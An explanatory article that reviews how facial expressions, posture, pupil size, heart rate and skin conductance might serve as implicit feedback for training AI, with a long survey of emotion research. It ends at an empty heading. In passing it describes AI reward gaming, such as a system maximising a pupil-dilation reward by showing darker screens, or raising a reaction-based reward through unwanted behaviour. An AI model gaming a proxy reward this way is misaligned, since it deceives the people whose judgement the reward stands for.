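# Facial expression, body language, pupil size, heart rate and skin conductance as training signals for AI

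## What the signals are and where they could enter training

Facial expression, body language, pupil size, heart rate and skin conductance are bodily signals that change while a person watches or uses a machine. A camera records the face and posture. An eye tracker, a camera aimed closely at the eyes, measures pupil size. Electrodes on the chest or a light sensor on the wrist measure heart rate, and a pair of electrodes on the fingers measures skin conductance, which rises when the sweat glands become active. Psychologists have recorded all of these signals for decades. More recently, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have treated them as information about how well a system is doing and used that information to train the system.

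### Rewards and ratings

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a thermostat as an example. The thermostat observes the room's temperature and turns the heater on or off. It earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. At first it switches at random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many attempts, the choices that led to reward become more likely, until the thermostat has a sensible rule, or policy, of turning the heater on only when the room is below 70°F.

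No instrument can measure whether an essay is helpful the way a thermometer measures temperature, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases the reward on people's judgements. For a language model, this takes three steps. Engineers first train the model to follow instructions. People then compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher scores.

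The reward model gives every answer a score r, and a simple formula turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible, by minimizing the sum of −log P over all the comparisons. Each score covers a whole answer, so if a reader disliked one sentence out of twenty, the comparison doesn't identify which one.

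RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. According to Lambert, developers also train models on worked examples and on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics. Bodily reactions add little when a computer can check the answer. They are better suited to what RLHF is already used for, which is training style, tact, comfort and other qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define.

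### Why researchers want more than ratings

Explicit feedback is a judgement that a person gives on purpose, such as a rating, a button press or a choice between two answers. It is easy to interpret, but people rarely give it. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied nine weeks of logs from 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. The developers could click thumbs up or thumbs down on any reply, but they did so on only about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, because people in the middle of their work have little reason to stop and grade their tools. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, cite a figure of 1–3% for the share of users who give such feedback, along with evidence that frequent requests for it can make users less satisfied.

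When a person trains an agent (a program that acts, for example in a game or through a robot) by pressing buttons, they give a lot of feedback at first but little later on. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, give this as a reason to look at trainers' faces instead. Fatigue is one explanation for the decline. Li (2024), in the survey *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems*, adds that tired trainers give worse feedback as well as less of it.

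Another explanation is that the agent has improved and deserves less comment. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) found that people graded virtual dogs on the change in their behaviour. Online workers trained the dogs with a slider that ran from punishment (−50) to praise (50), and in the last round every dog took the same mediocre route. Workers whose dog had previously behaved badly gave its first step 9.8 on average, while those whose dog had been mediocre all along gave the same step −18.3 and those whose dog had been good gave it −10.8.

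A camera helps replace the missing feedback if trainers stop pressing buttons because they are tired, since frowning takes no extra work. But if they stop because the agent now does what they expect, their faces will probably show less reaction too.

Implicit feedback is information about how a person judges a system's behaviour, taken from reactions that the person did not make in order to instruct it. *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (2018) traces the distinction between implicit and explicit feedback to information retrieval, the study of search, where people choose documents for their own purposes and may not know that the system learns from their choices. By this definition, a trainer who smiles because they were told that smiles count as praise is giving explicit feedback. Metz, Lindner and colleagues use the term differently in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback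 for Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They also call a deliberate spoken complaint implicit, because software has to interpret it before it becomes a number, and they treat intention as a separate question.

Implicit feedback is more plentiful than ratings, even without sensors. Nam and colleagues found a positive or negative tone in about 8% of turns, more than thirteen times the rate of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But implicit feedback is harder to learn from. A user may like an answer without copying it, as *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out, and some kinds of answer attract more reactions than others regardless of quality. Similarly, a user with a blank face may still like the answer. Approval can also be misplaced. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that the prompts behind positive feedback were slightly worse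 and more toxic than a random sample, and gives an example of a user responding warmly to a model that has broken its safety rules.

Chang and colleagues tested whether reactions add anything that the text of an answer lacks. They recorded the mouse movements and webcam-estimated gaze of 59 online workers as they questioned language models and judged the answers. Reward models that used only the text picked the preferred answer about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Adding mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%. Removing the mouse data reduced accuracy more than removing the gaze data, partly because readers have to scroll through long answers. A good part of the gain therefore needed no camera, and bodily signals will have to outperform data that is this easy to collect.

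### Arousal, valence and the nerves behind them

Psychologists often place feelings on two scales. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is. Arousal is how activated the person is, from drowsy to agitated. Delight and terror are both high in arousal, while contentment and boredom are low. A reward depends mainly on valence, because it has to separate good from bad.

Pupil size, heart rate and skin conductance mainly reflect arousal, which can be pleasant or unpleasant. A reader's pulse can race because an answer thrilled her or because it appalled her. The autonomic nervous system, which runs the organs without deliberate effort, controls the pupils, heart and sweat glands. Its sympathetic branch prepares the body for action by speeding up the heart, widening the pupils and activating the sweat glands. Its parasympathetic branch supports rest and digestion, and it slows the heart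 and narrows the pupils. Only sympathetic nerves drive the sweat glands of the fingers and palms, so skin conductance is a fairly clean measure of sympathetic activity. Heart rate is harder to interpret, since a faster pulse can come from more sympathetic activity or less parasympathetic activity. Pupil size also depends on both branches, and on light, so a brighter screen will shrink the pupils whatever the viewer thinks of the content.

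Facial expressions and posture depend on skeletal muscles, which people can also move at will. A smile or a grimace can show whether a reaction is positive or negative, which makes the face attractive as a source of reward. But people can suppress an expression or fake one, for example out of politeness. Even a sincere expression can mislead. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* that a smile may come from satisfaction, amusement or frustration. One could take the direction of a judgement from the face and its strength from skin conductance, but that works only if both are responding to the same thing.

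### From a grimace to a number

Metz and colleagues use a running example in which a household robot carries a dripping mop across the carpet and its owner grimaces. The grimace can change the robot only through a chain of five links, each of which rests on an assumption: the reaction itself, a sensor, a set of features, a decoder and a training signal.

Treating an owner's grimace as feedback on a robot's action assumes that the action caused the grimace and that the grimace expresses a judgement of the action. The owner may instead have been grimacing at a bad email.

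Next, the sensor has to catch the reaction. Owners turn away from cameras and wristbands slip. Some expressions last less than half a second.

Software then reduces the recording to features, a short list of numbers. For faces, these are often action units, each representing the movement of one facial muscle or muscle group, such as raising the inner eyebrow. Reducing the recording this way assumes that the discarded detail doesn't matter, but averaging over a second to reduce noise, for example, can also erase a flinch.

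A decoder turns the features into an estimate of the person's state or judgement, such as an 80% chance of disapproval. Its developers fitted it to earlier labelled recordings. They assume that the people and situations in those recordings resemble this owner in this room, and that the labels measured disapproval.

The last link attaches a value to some piece of the robot's behaviour. Metz and colleagues write the whole translation as φ: m → (T, r), where m is the raw measurement, T is the target (the stretch of behaviour the feedback is about) and r is the value. For a slider, φ is almost trivial because the interface fixes the target and the person picks the value, but for a grimace, a statistical model has to infer both the target and the value.

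Finding T is the problem of credit assignment, which means working out which earlier action a reaction refers to. Even deliberate feedback arrives 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late, according to MacGlashan and colleagues. Their robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so the feedback referred to an action roughly 6 to 24 decisions earlier. The timing of spontaneous reactions is less regular, and people sometimes wince before a collision because they see it coming.

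The value r is also complicated, because the dog experiment suggests that feedback behaves less like a fixed reward than like an advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Q is the total future reward expected after taking action a in situation s, and V is the total expected from the agent's usual behaviour there. As the agent masters the best action, that action becomes its usual behaviour, and the advantage shrinks to zero. Praise fades in the same way. An algorithm that treats fading praise or fading smiles as falling reward may then unlearn what it has just learned. MacGlashan and colleagues describe a robot task in which an earlier method, TAMER, could fail like this.

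As an illustration, if each of the five assumptions held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold together only 59% of the time. Random errors are less worrying than systematic ones because they tend to average out over many reactions. A systematic error, such as mistaking every frown of concentration for disapproval, does not average out, and collecting more data reinforces it.

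### Six uses

How much these errors matter depends on what the signal is for.

| Use | Example |
|---|---|
| As the reward | A game-playing agent gets +1 when the player smiles and −1 when the player frowns. |
| As a weight on explicit ratings | A rating counts half if the rater's posture and pupils suggested drowsiness. |
| For credit assignment | A reader rates an answer as bad, and the penalty falls on the paragraph where her skin conductance jumped. |
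| As data a model learns to predict | A driving model learns to predict the passenger's heart rate as well as the road ahead. |
| As context read at run time | A tutoring program simplifies its explanation when the student looks puzzled. |
| As a cue to stop or ask | A robot arm halts and asks for instructions when the person beside it flinches. |

Using the reaction as the reward is the simplest design and the most demanding. In the version Li describes, the human's contribution H is added to the task reward R, giving R + H. Every step from the person's reaction to the value of H then has to be reliable, and training rewards any behaviour that raises H, including behaviour nobody wanted.

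Using the bodily signal only to weight each comparison is safer, because the rating still determines which answer was better. The reward model minimises −w·log P, where P is the probability it assigns to the rater's preference and w is the weight, between 0 and 1. A poor decoder will discount good ratings or give some raters more influence than others, but it cannot reverse a rater's preference.

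Button-based training already has a crude method of credit assignment. MacGlashan and colleagues keep a running record of recent decisions, called an eligibility trace, in which each decision's share of the credit shrinks by a constant factor at every step. With a factor of 0.9, a decision ten steps old gets about a third of the credit of the newest one. A signal with a sharp onset could replace this fixed rule by indicating more directly which decision the person reacted to. For this purpose, *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) suggests using eye tracking to match brain signals to successive parts of a model's answer. It also lists heart rate, skin conductance and facial muscle activity as further measures to record.

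A model can learn to predict people's reactions without being trained to elicit them. But a reward model is also a predictor, one of human judgements, whose output developers have chosen to maximise. One change to the training code could turn the driving model's estimate of a passenger's pulse into a reward.

The tutor and the robot arm can work without any change to the underlying model. If the tutor misreads a face, the student sits through one needless explanation, whereas the effects of a mistaken reward stay in the model after training. A sudden jump in arousal may also be reason enough to pause, even if it is unclear whether the person is pleased or frightened, so pupil size and skin conductance could be useful here despite being weak evidence of approval. Some measurements can help without showing approval or disapproval. Metz and colleagues give the example of thinking time, which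 may indicate how much a person knows and so help a system interpret that person's other feedback.

### Compared with recording the brain

Brain recording could give a more direct view of the same judgements. Donoso compares three methods. Electroencephalography (EEG), which uses electrodes on the scalp, is cheap, portable and fast but poor at locating activity. Functional magnetic resonance imaging locates activity well, but it is slow and expensive, and the person has to lie still in a scanner. Electrodes on the surface of the brain are fast and precise but require surgery. Cameras and wristbands are easier to use than any of these, and many people already own both, which also makes it easier to record someone without their noticing. They are usually slower than EEG. A face or a pupil can respond within a second, while a sweat response typically begins one to three seconds after its cause.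 The larger difference is in how well the signals distinguish mental processes. Brain activity can help to separate expected reward from confidence or effort, although Donoso concedes that inferring a mental process from an active region is not straightforward. Heart rate hardly separates them at all. Still, a signal may not need to be very accurate to be useful. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) describes robot control learned with feedback decoded from EEG. The decoding was only moderately accurate, yet late in training the results for several participants matched those of agents that received a detailed reward written by hand.

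## Studies of what faces and bodies reveal

Psychologists largely agree on how to record facial movements but have argued for decades about what they mean. A system that treats smiles as praise therefore relies on a disputed interpretation.

### Coding movement

Most researchers describe faces with the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It numbers facial movements, which it calls action units. Unit 4 lowers the brows, unit 6 raises the cheeks and unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips. Units 6 and 12 together make the Duchenne smile, which wrinkles the skin beside the eyes and has long been considered the mark of real happiness.

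*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a long review of the evidence on faces and emotion, stresses that the codes are only descriptions. Unit 4 means a lowered brow, whether the person was angry, puzzled or squinting at the sun. Coders train for many weeks and then go through video frame by frame. Experts reach an agreement of about 0.80 on individual units, where 1 would be perfect. Electrodes on the skin can detect contractions too small to see, but people tolerate only a few on the face at a time. Most of the 123 electrode studies identified in the review sampled between one and six muscles.

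Software does the coding in stages. It finds the face in each frame and places landmarks on it, such as the corners of the mouth and the ends of the eyebrows. It uses how the landmarks shift together to calculate three angles of the head (up and down, left and right, and tilt towards a shoulder), so a nod appears as a swing in the first angle. A classifier trained on expert-coded images then estimates which action units are active. A similar program marks keypoints on the body, such as the shoulders, elbows and hips, and can calculate lean, speed and jerkiness from them. An ordinary camera is enough for this. In *Pose-derived kinematic features and embodied psychological functioning in Wushu Taolu*, Li, Yang and Zhang (2026) filmed 298 Chinese students performing a martial-arts routine and used the program MediaPipe Pose to reduce each video to six measures of movement.

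According to Barrett and colleagues, automatic coding matched expert coders more than 90% of the time on posed, well-lit faces seen from the front. On everyday images in a 2017 contest, accuracy fell below 83%. Even that figure overstates how well the programs detected movements, because most action units are absent from most images, so a program that always answered "absent" would often be right. The F1 score, which penalizes both missed movements and false alarms, was below 0.65 out of 1. Those results are nine years old, but even perfect coding would not establish what a lowered brow means.

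Commercial programs often give each face a score for anger, happiness or sadness. *Mismatching Expressions* (2026), a comparison of autistic and non-autistic people's expressions, used the movements of facial landmarks instead, partly because earlier work had criticised the accuracy of such scores. This choice affected the findings, since expressions could look more or less intense depending on which region of the face the researchers examined. A developer can also learn a reward directly from movements, without naming an emotion.

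### The dispute over expression

Ekman's basic-emotion view holds that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have a characteristic expression that people everywhere share. Anger, for example, brings furrowed brows, wide eyes and tightened lips. This pattern is a prototype, so a particular angry face may lack one feature or include an extra one. People also learn display rules, which are norms about when to hide or exaggerate a feeling. Early support came from experiments, some in remote societies, in which people matched photographs of posed faces to emotion words or stories. They chose the predicted match about half the time overall, which was better than chance. In a poll of hundreds of prominent emotion researchers, 80% agreed that some facial displays are universal expressions of emotion.

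*Facial Displays Are Tools for Social Influence* (Crivelli and Fridlund, 2018) argues that facial displays signal what a person is likely to do next and serve to change what others do, rather than expressing inner states. Fridlund began developing this account in the 1990s from research on animal signals. For example, a smile might invite someone to stay, while a scowl might warn them off. The pair's best-known evidence comes from the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea, where people understand a wide-eyed gasp as a threat, while Westerners read it as fear. Trobriand carvings of flying witches have shown the expression as a threat for more than a century.

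Crivelli and Fridlund also complain that basic-emotion researchers invoke display rules only when a result contradicts their theory. Crivelli and Fridlund's own account has a similar weakness, because it attributes solitary smiles to an imagined audience, and it is hard to think of a solitary smile that this could not explain.

Their list of possible audiences includes virtual agents. If they are right, someone who scowls at a chatbot may be trying to make it stop, and the scowl would be useful feedback because it would at least be about the chatbot. But they also expect people to bluff. Users who discover that a system responds to their faces could start faking expressions to get what they want.

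Barrett defends a third position, that the brain constructs each emotion to suit the situation, so expressions of anger vary as much as the situations that provoke it. In a review that sets the theories aside, she and her colleagues examine whether anyone can reasonably infer an emotion from a face. That requires the probability of the emotion given the face, P(happy | smile), but most experiments estimate the reverse, P(smile | happy), by inducing an emotion and observing the face. Calculating the first from the second also requires knowing how often people smile when they are not happy. They therefore look for reliability (people in a given state usually make the predicted face), specificity (they seldom make it in other states) and generalisability (both hold across situations and cultures). They add validity, meaning that the person really was in the state in question, and consider it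 almost untested.

The sides have moved closer on some points. In Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, the basic-emotion researchers Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and they now also look for signals in the voice, gaze, head and body. Van Heijst (2025) argues that basic-emotion and constructionist theories address different questions and can complement each other. In practice, the usefulness of facial expressions for training depends on how often people show the predicted expression when they feel the emotion.

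### How often the predicted face appears

People don't often show the facial expression predicted for the emotion they feel. *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) pooled studies that induced one of the six basic emotions and measured the face. People showed the full predicted expression about 13% of the time, or 23% when partial expressions were counted. The correlation between the strength of the reported emotion and the strength of the predicted expression averaged 0.30. The link between emotion and expression was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise.

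Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023) drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers in a reply entitled *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*. They pointed out that the association is up to 50% larger than a typical finding in social psychology, and larger than about three-quarters of the pooled effects reported in earlier reviews in the field. They also objected to the exclusion of some studies, including those that compared the same person at different moments, and argued that including them would have shown a stronger link.

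Both sides can be right, because they are judging the number by different standards. A correlation of 0.30 is a respectable finding about people in general and a poor guide to one person's feelings at one moment, since it accounts for only 9% of the variation. A training system, however, can collect many reactions. Suppose that n people see the same output and feel the same about it, that each face tracks the feeling with correlation r, and that their errors are independent. Across many outputs, the average expression then tracks the feeling with correlation

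r_n = r / √(r² + (1 − r²)/n)

If r = 0.30 for one viewer, averaging across ten viewers raises the correlation to 0.71, and averaging across a hundred raises it to 0.95. The excluded comparisons within one person also matter, because a system that has a record of a user's usual expression can look for departures from it. A weak correlation alone therefore does not rule out facial expression as a training signal. Errors that all point in the same direction would be the more serious problem.

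Barrett and colleagues describe two field studies of judo fighters who had just won their matches. Only 8 of 55 winners in one study and 25 of 119 in the other produced a Duchenne smile. Interaction with the audience predicted these smiles better than the fighters' reported happiness did. A system that rewarded smiles in that setting would partly be rewarding interaction with the audience.

Researchers cannot always be sure which emotion they have induced. In one early study, babies scowled when an experimenter took away a cookie and left it in view but out of reach, and the researchers took the scowl for anger. Years later, members of the same team decided that such faces went with distress more generally. A decoder trained on labels guessed from the situation learns to reproduce those guesses. People's own ratings of their emotions avoid some of this guesswork, but may not match their faces.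 *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 148 Korean adults who watched joyful, sad, frightening and neutral videos, and found that they diverged.

### Smiling at a broken form

Studies that count how often an emotion produces the predicted facial expression seldom report how often the same expression appears with a different emotion. Hoque, McDuff and Picard (2012) found a striking example in *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles*. They first asked 15 employees of a large company to describe a frustrating experience and a delightful one to a cartoon figure on a screen, and encouraged them to show the feeling. Close to 90% did not smile while acting frustrated.

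The researchers then tried to cause real frustration in 27 graduate students, who thought they were testing a web form. The form rejected their answers, first over the format of the date and then over the length of a paragraph about themselves. It then presented a distorted-text puzzle that accepted no answer. A large timer ran throughout, alongside an invented statistic that 94.5% of previous participants had finished in under two minutes. Finally, the program prompted them to explain to the camera why they had been so slow. The researchers excluded three students who had seen through the trick. Close to 90% of the rest smiled while frustrated, although they were alone in the room and later reported strong frustration.

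A short calculation shows what this does to a smile as evidence. Observing a smile multiplies the odds that a person is delighted rather than frustrated by

P(smile | delighted) / P(smile | frustrated)

If we assume for simplicity that everyone smiles when delighted, a smile in the acted data multiplies the odds of delight by 1/0.1, or 10, which raises an even chance to 91%. In the natural data, the factor is 1/0.9, or about 1.1, which raises an even chance to only 53%. A developer who tested a smile reward on actors would think it excellent, but it would give the system almost no information about real users with a broken form.

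Classifiers had the same difficulty. The best one used features of the face and voice averaged over each clip, and it sorted acted clips into frustration, delight and neutral with 88% accuracy. On natural clips the best result was 48%, compared with 38% for always choosing the most common category.

The timing of the smile carried more information. The researchers took clips of 34 natural smiles, 20 from students filling out the form and 14 from students watching a funny video of a laughing baby, and measured how strong each smile was from moment to moment. Delighted smiles tended to build gradually, while some frustrated students began with a big social smile and then dropped it. Ten people who watched the clips without sound identified 84% of the delighted smiles but only 54% of the frustrated ones. A classifier that used the timing classified 92% of the clips correctly, including every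 frustrated smile.

That last figure probably overstates how much timing reveals. The delighted smiles lasted longer on average, 13.8 seconds against 7.5, and the program padded shorter clips with zeros to equalise their length, so it could have learned partly to tell long clips from short ones. The 34 smiles also came from at most 27 people, so some people appeared in both the training and test clips. Independent evidence that the course of a smile matters comes from *The portrait of Dorian Gray* (Straulino, Scarpazza and colleagues, 2025), which tracked faces in three dimensions and found that spontaneous smiles were smaller and slower than posed ones. Software that keeps only the peak of a smile discards its timing, and a reward for the biggest smile may favour polite smiles.

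Hoque and colleagues suggest that the students smiled out of courtesy or to keep themselves going. The students were all from one elite university, and other groups may cope differently. Even so, this experiment is the closest of these studies to what a training system would face, a person alone with software that isn't working. It also shows that the error can be systematic. If frustrated users tend to smile, averaging the faces of a thousand of them would not remove the error.

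### Bodies, posture and gesture

When a face is ambiguous, the body sometimes shows whether the emotion is positive or negative. In *Body cues, not facial expressions, discriminate between intense positive and negative emotions* (Aviezer, Trope and Todorov, 2012), viewers saw photographs of people at moments of extreme emotion, such as victory and defeat. They could tell positive from negative moments from the body alone, but not from the face alone. The researchers then put winning faces on losing bodies and losing faces on winning bodies. Viewers' judgements mostly followed the body, according to Princeton University's *Don't read my lips!* (2013), though they believed they could see the feeling in the face.

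The main result has held up fairly well. The experiment's page in FORRT's atlas of replications lists a successful repeat from 2018 and a series of five experiments from 2026 with mixed results. The 2026 series again found the effect on how positive or negative people judged the images to be. The experiment's relevance to everyday software is less certain, because people reading a chatbot's answer rarely make triumphant gestures such as clenching both fists, and a laptop camera captures little below the shoulders. The experiment applies better to games, sport and robots that share a room with people.

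People who label recordings while seeing the face and body together may report a smile of joy that the face alone doesn't show. A decoder trained with those labels on close-ups of the face would lack the cue behind them, which was in the arms.

Posture in calmer moments gives only faint signals. Some researchers expect people to lean towards what they like and away from what they dislike, and to go still when threatened. They test this by having people look at pictures while standing on a force plate, which registers shifts in balance. *The Effects of Exposure to Pleasant and Unpleasant Stimuli on Body Posture* (2025) pooled 44 such studies with 1,756 participants. Posture differed slightly between pleasant and unpleasant material, but not clearly between either of these and neutral material. The results varied a good deal between studies, and the authors suspect that details of study design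 account for some of the effects.

Individual experiments can still find a link between emotion and posture. *Effects of arousal and valence on standing kinematics and kinetics* (Takahashi, Kaneko and Nakazawa, 2025) used motion capture on 22 young men who stood looking at pictures for 72 seconds at a time. Unpleasant pictures made them sway less. But a seated user also keeps still when absorbed in a task, so it would be risky to penalize an AI whenever its user keeps still.

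How people move may reveal more about their emotions than the position of their bodies. *An enculturation-induced joy bias for emotion recognition in full-body-movement* (2025) summarises experiments in which people walk, knock, drink or wave in an angry, fearful or happy way. Angry movements change speed quickly, fearful ones are often jerky and joyful ones are fluid. *The expression of awe* (2026) describes a larger study in which untrained people expressed 34 emotional states with their whole bodies. Viewers in the United States gave more than 29,000 ratings and recognised awe two and a half times as often as chance would predict.

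In all these cases, though, people were showing an emotion on request, and the frustrated-smile experiment shows how far such performances can differ from what people do unprompted. These cases do show that bodies can convey emotion when people intend them to, so gesture is more promising as a way for people to instruct a robot than as a way to detect opinions they aren't trying to express.

### Culture and company

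Large studies find that facial expressions have much in common across cultures. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) analysed 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 videos, mostly from people in North America, Europe and Japan. Facial movements predicted at least 12 dimensions of what people reported feeling, many more than the traditional six emotions. Similar experiences went with similar movements across cultures, but many of the movements differed in intensity in Japan. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (2026), a review, reached a similar conclusion about spontaneous expressions, and found that people from East Asian groups tended to tone theirs down more.

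A difference in intensity alone can bias training. If a system adds up smile strength across all its users, people from more expressive groups have more influence on what it learns, and a reserved audience looks dissatisfied. Measuring each person against their own baseline removes much of this bias, but it doesn't help where the same movement has a different meaning, as with the Trobriand gasp. Another example, from Barrett and colleagues, is the quick raising of the eyebrows, which means "yes" in Samoa but which adults in Japan consider a rude greeting.

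Asking people to pose can hide cultural differences. In *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople* (2019), participants' faces clearly showed the target emotions when they worked from photographs of the standard faces, but only happiness and surprise when they responded to a described situation. A collection of posed faces may therefore record how well people know the stereotyped expressions.

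People's expressions also change when they are in company. *A radical new theory proposes that facial expressions are not emotional displays* (Young, 2018) describes a classic study of ten-pin bowling in which players who bowled a strike smiled when they turned to face their friends, not while they were facing the pins. *Putting the Social in Emotions* (2025) reports that people laugh more at pleasant videos and make stronger faces at bad smells when they are with others than when they are alone. Crivelli and Fridlund take such results as support for their view. Basic-emotion researchers can reply that company strengthens the feeling or makes people less restrained in showing it.

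The same chatbot joke will get a bigger smile from someone among friends than from someone alone at a desk. People can also hold back their reactions. *Laughter regulation in solitary and social contexts varies across emotion regulation strategies* (2025) reports experiments in which participants who suppressed their laughter at jokes showed less facial muscle activity but did not consistently find the jokes less funny.

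### A smile, a frown and a nod

A smile is reasonable evidence that a person is responding to something that just happened, but how strongly it indicates approval depends on the setting. During a comedy, where frustration is unlikely, a developer can treat more smiling as a modest sign of more enjoyment, especially when comparing one viewer's reactions to different scenes. During a task that can fail, a smile alone should not raise the reward. The system would first need data on whether the task succeeded, and it would do better using how the smile changes from start to finish than using only its peak intensity. In either setting, the absence of a smile should not be treated as disapproval.

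Frowns, conversely, do not always signal displeasure. People also lower their brows when they are confused or concentrating, and someone working through a good but difficult proof may frown for an hour. Penalising frowns would push a tutoring system towards easy material. A frown does justify a closer look at what the person does next. If faces indicate what people are about to do, as Crivelli and Fridlund propose, developers can train a decoder to predict whether a frowning user will rephrase the question, undo the change or carry on reading. This method could be useful even if their theory is wrong about emotion. The system's logs record those actions, so nobody has to guess at the user's inner state to label the data.

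A nod is more like a word than an involuntary reaction. If a robot asks "Is this the right cup?" and the person nods, the robot can treat the nod as explicit feedback meaning yes, provided the person comes from a culture where nodding means yes (in Bulgaria it traditionally means no). Listeners also nod to show that they are following what someone is saying. A voice assistant that counted those nods as agreement would wrongly record that it had persuaded people who were only signaling it to continue.

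## Studies of what pupils, heartbeats and sweat reveal

Signals from the autonomic nervous system are harder to fake than facial expressions, because few people can widen their pupils or make their palms sweat at will. *Modulating cortical excitability and cortical arousal by pupil self-regulation* (2025), however, describes experiments in which people learned to change their pupil size with biofeedback. A bigger difficulty is that pupils, hearts and sweat glands respond far more strongly to light, exertion and heat than to most opinions, so a training system needs data on what else was happening when the signal changed.

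### Light and the pupil

Two muscles in the iris set the width of the pupil. The parasympathetic nervous system controls a ring-shaped muscle that narrows the pupil. The sympathetic nervous system controls the other muscle, whose fibres run outwards like spokes and widen it. Eye trackers film the eye in infrared light, which is invisible and does not make the pupil shrink. Software finds the dark disc of the pupil in each frame, fits an ellipse to its edge and calculates a diameter.

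Pupil reactions to a mental task are small. *Investigating the test–retest reliability and behavioral correlates of pupil responses* (2026) reports changes of about 0.1 to 0.5 mm, lasting one or two seconds. Changes this small are hard to measure with an ordinary webcam. If the webcam captures a scene 70 cm wide in 1,920 pixels, each pixel covers 0.36 mm, so a typical reaction changes the width of the pupil by about one pixel.

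Light has a much larger effect. In *Tuning the Senses*, a review of how pupil movements affect vision, Mathôt (2020) reports that bright light can shrink the pupil from about 8 mm to about 2 mm, which cuts the light entering the eye by a factor of 16. The pupil starts to shrink 200 to 250 milliseconds after the light appears and is at its smallest one to two seconds later. It widens more slowly. *A haploscope based binocular pupillometer system* measured a time constant (the time needed to complete about 63% of a change) of 250 milliseconds for shrinking and 1,260 for widening. When a dark page replaces a bright one, the pupil therefore keeps widening for several seconds, which looks much like growing excitement in a recording.

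A formula that Parry Moon and Domina Spencer published in 1944 gives a sense of scale. It estimates the diameter D in millimetres from the brightness L of the scene, in candelas per square metre (cd/m²):

D = 4.9 − 3 tanh(0.4 log₁₀ L)

A dark page at 10 cd/m² gives a pupil diameter of 3.8 mm, and a white page at 200 cd/m² gives 2.7 mm. That difference of about 1 mm is at least twice the change a strong mental reaction would cause. Even doubling the brightness from 50 to 100 cd/m² shrinks the pupil by 0.2 mm, enough to cancel a moderate dilation. The formula assumes a scene that fills the view, so a laptop in a well-lit room would have less effect. But an AI system that chooses what appears on the screen also controls its brightness, so if it were rewarded for pupil dilation, it could do well just by showing darker pictures.

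Keeping the screen at a constant brightness removes only part of the problem. Mathôt describes an experiment in which people stared at the centre of a screen that was half bright and half dark. A brief movement on one side drew their attention but not their eyes, and their pupils were smaller when that side was bright. Remembering or imagining something bright can also shrink the pupil slightly. Looking from a distant object to a near one shrinks it too, while spreading attention over a wide area enlarges it. Schaefer, in *Breathing Syncs with Pupil Size, Revealing a New Mind-Body Link*, reports that the pupil also changes with breathing and is smallest around the start of an in-breath and largest during the out-breath. Researchers disagree about whether the direction of gaze distorts the measurement. *Workload assessment for mental arithmetic tasks using the task-evoked pupillary response*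 cites one study that found a systematic error and another that argued that fitting an ellipse avoids it.

### Mental effort

The pupil also widens when people think hard. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Jackson Beatty demonstrated this in 1966 with a memory test. *Pupil Dilation as an Index of Workload* (Beatty, 1980) describes how people listened to strings of three to seven digits at one digit per second, waited two seconds and repeated them. Their pupils widened with each digit, peaked during the pause and shrank again as they spoke. Longer strings produced a higher peak. In later measurements from another laboratory, which Beatty found closely matched the originals, pupils widened by roughly 0.2 mm for two digits, 0.4 mm for four and more than 0.5 mm for seven.

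How much the pupil widened depended on the kind of mental work as well as the amount. Four unrelated words widened it more than four digits did, and adding one to each of the four digits before repeating them widened it more than either. In *A Pupillometric Index of Operator Workload* (1980), Beatty reports a check on whether pupil size followed mental load. People did the digit task while watching for a particular letter, and they became worse at spotting it when their pupils were widest.

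The pupil stopped widening beyond about seven digits, which is as many as most people can remember. Someone who is just managing can therefore have pupils as wide as someone who is overloaded. To tell them apart, a developer would need to record whether the person answered correctly.

These results suggest that pupil size would work better for weighting ratings than as a reward. If a rater's pupils dilate in response to a difficult pair of answers, the rater is at least working on them. Dilation would be hard to interpret as a reward because rich explanations and muddled ones both demand effort.

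Beatty presented this research to an airline pilots' association in 1978, and a NASA researcher asked how pupil measurements could work with cockpit displays whose brightness kept changing. Beatty called the problem severe. His laboratory had used displays of constant brightness and low contrast, and he advised testing separate tasks in a laboratory before trying to measure a pilot's pupils with sunlight coming through one window. The same problem affects pupil measurements of people using chatbots that display images and video.

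### Pleasant and unpleasant pictures

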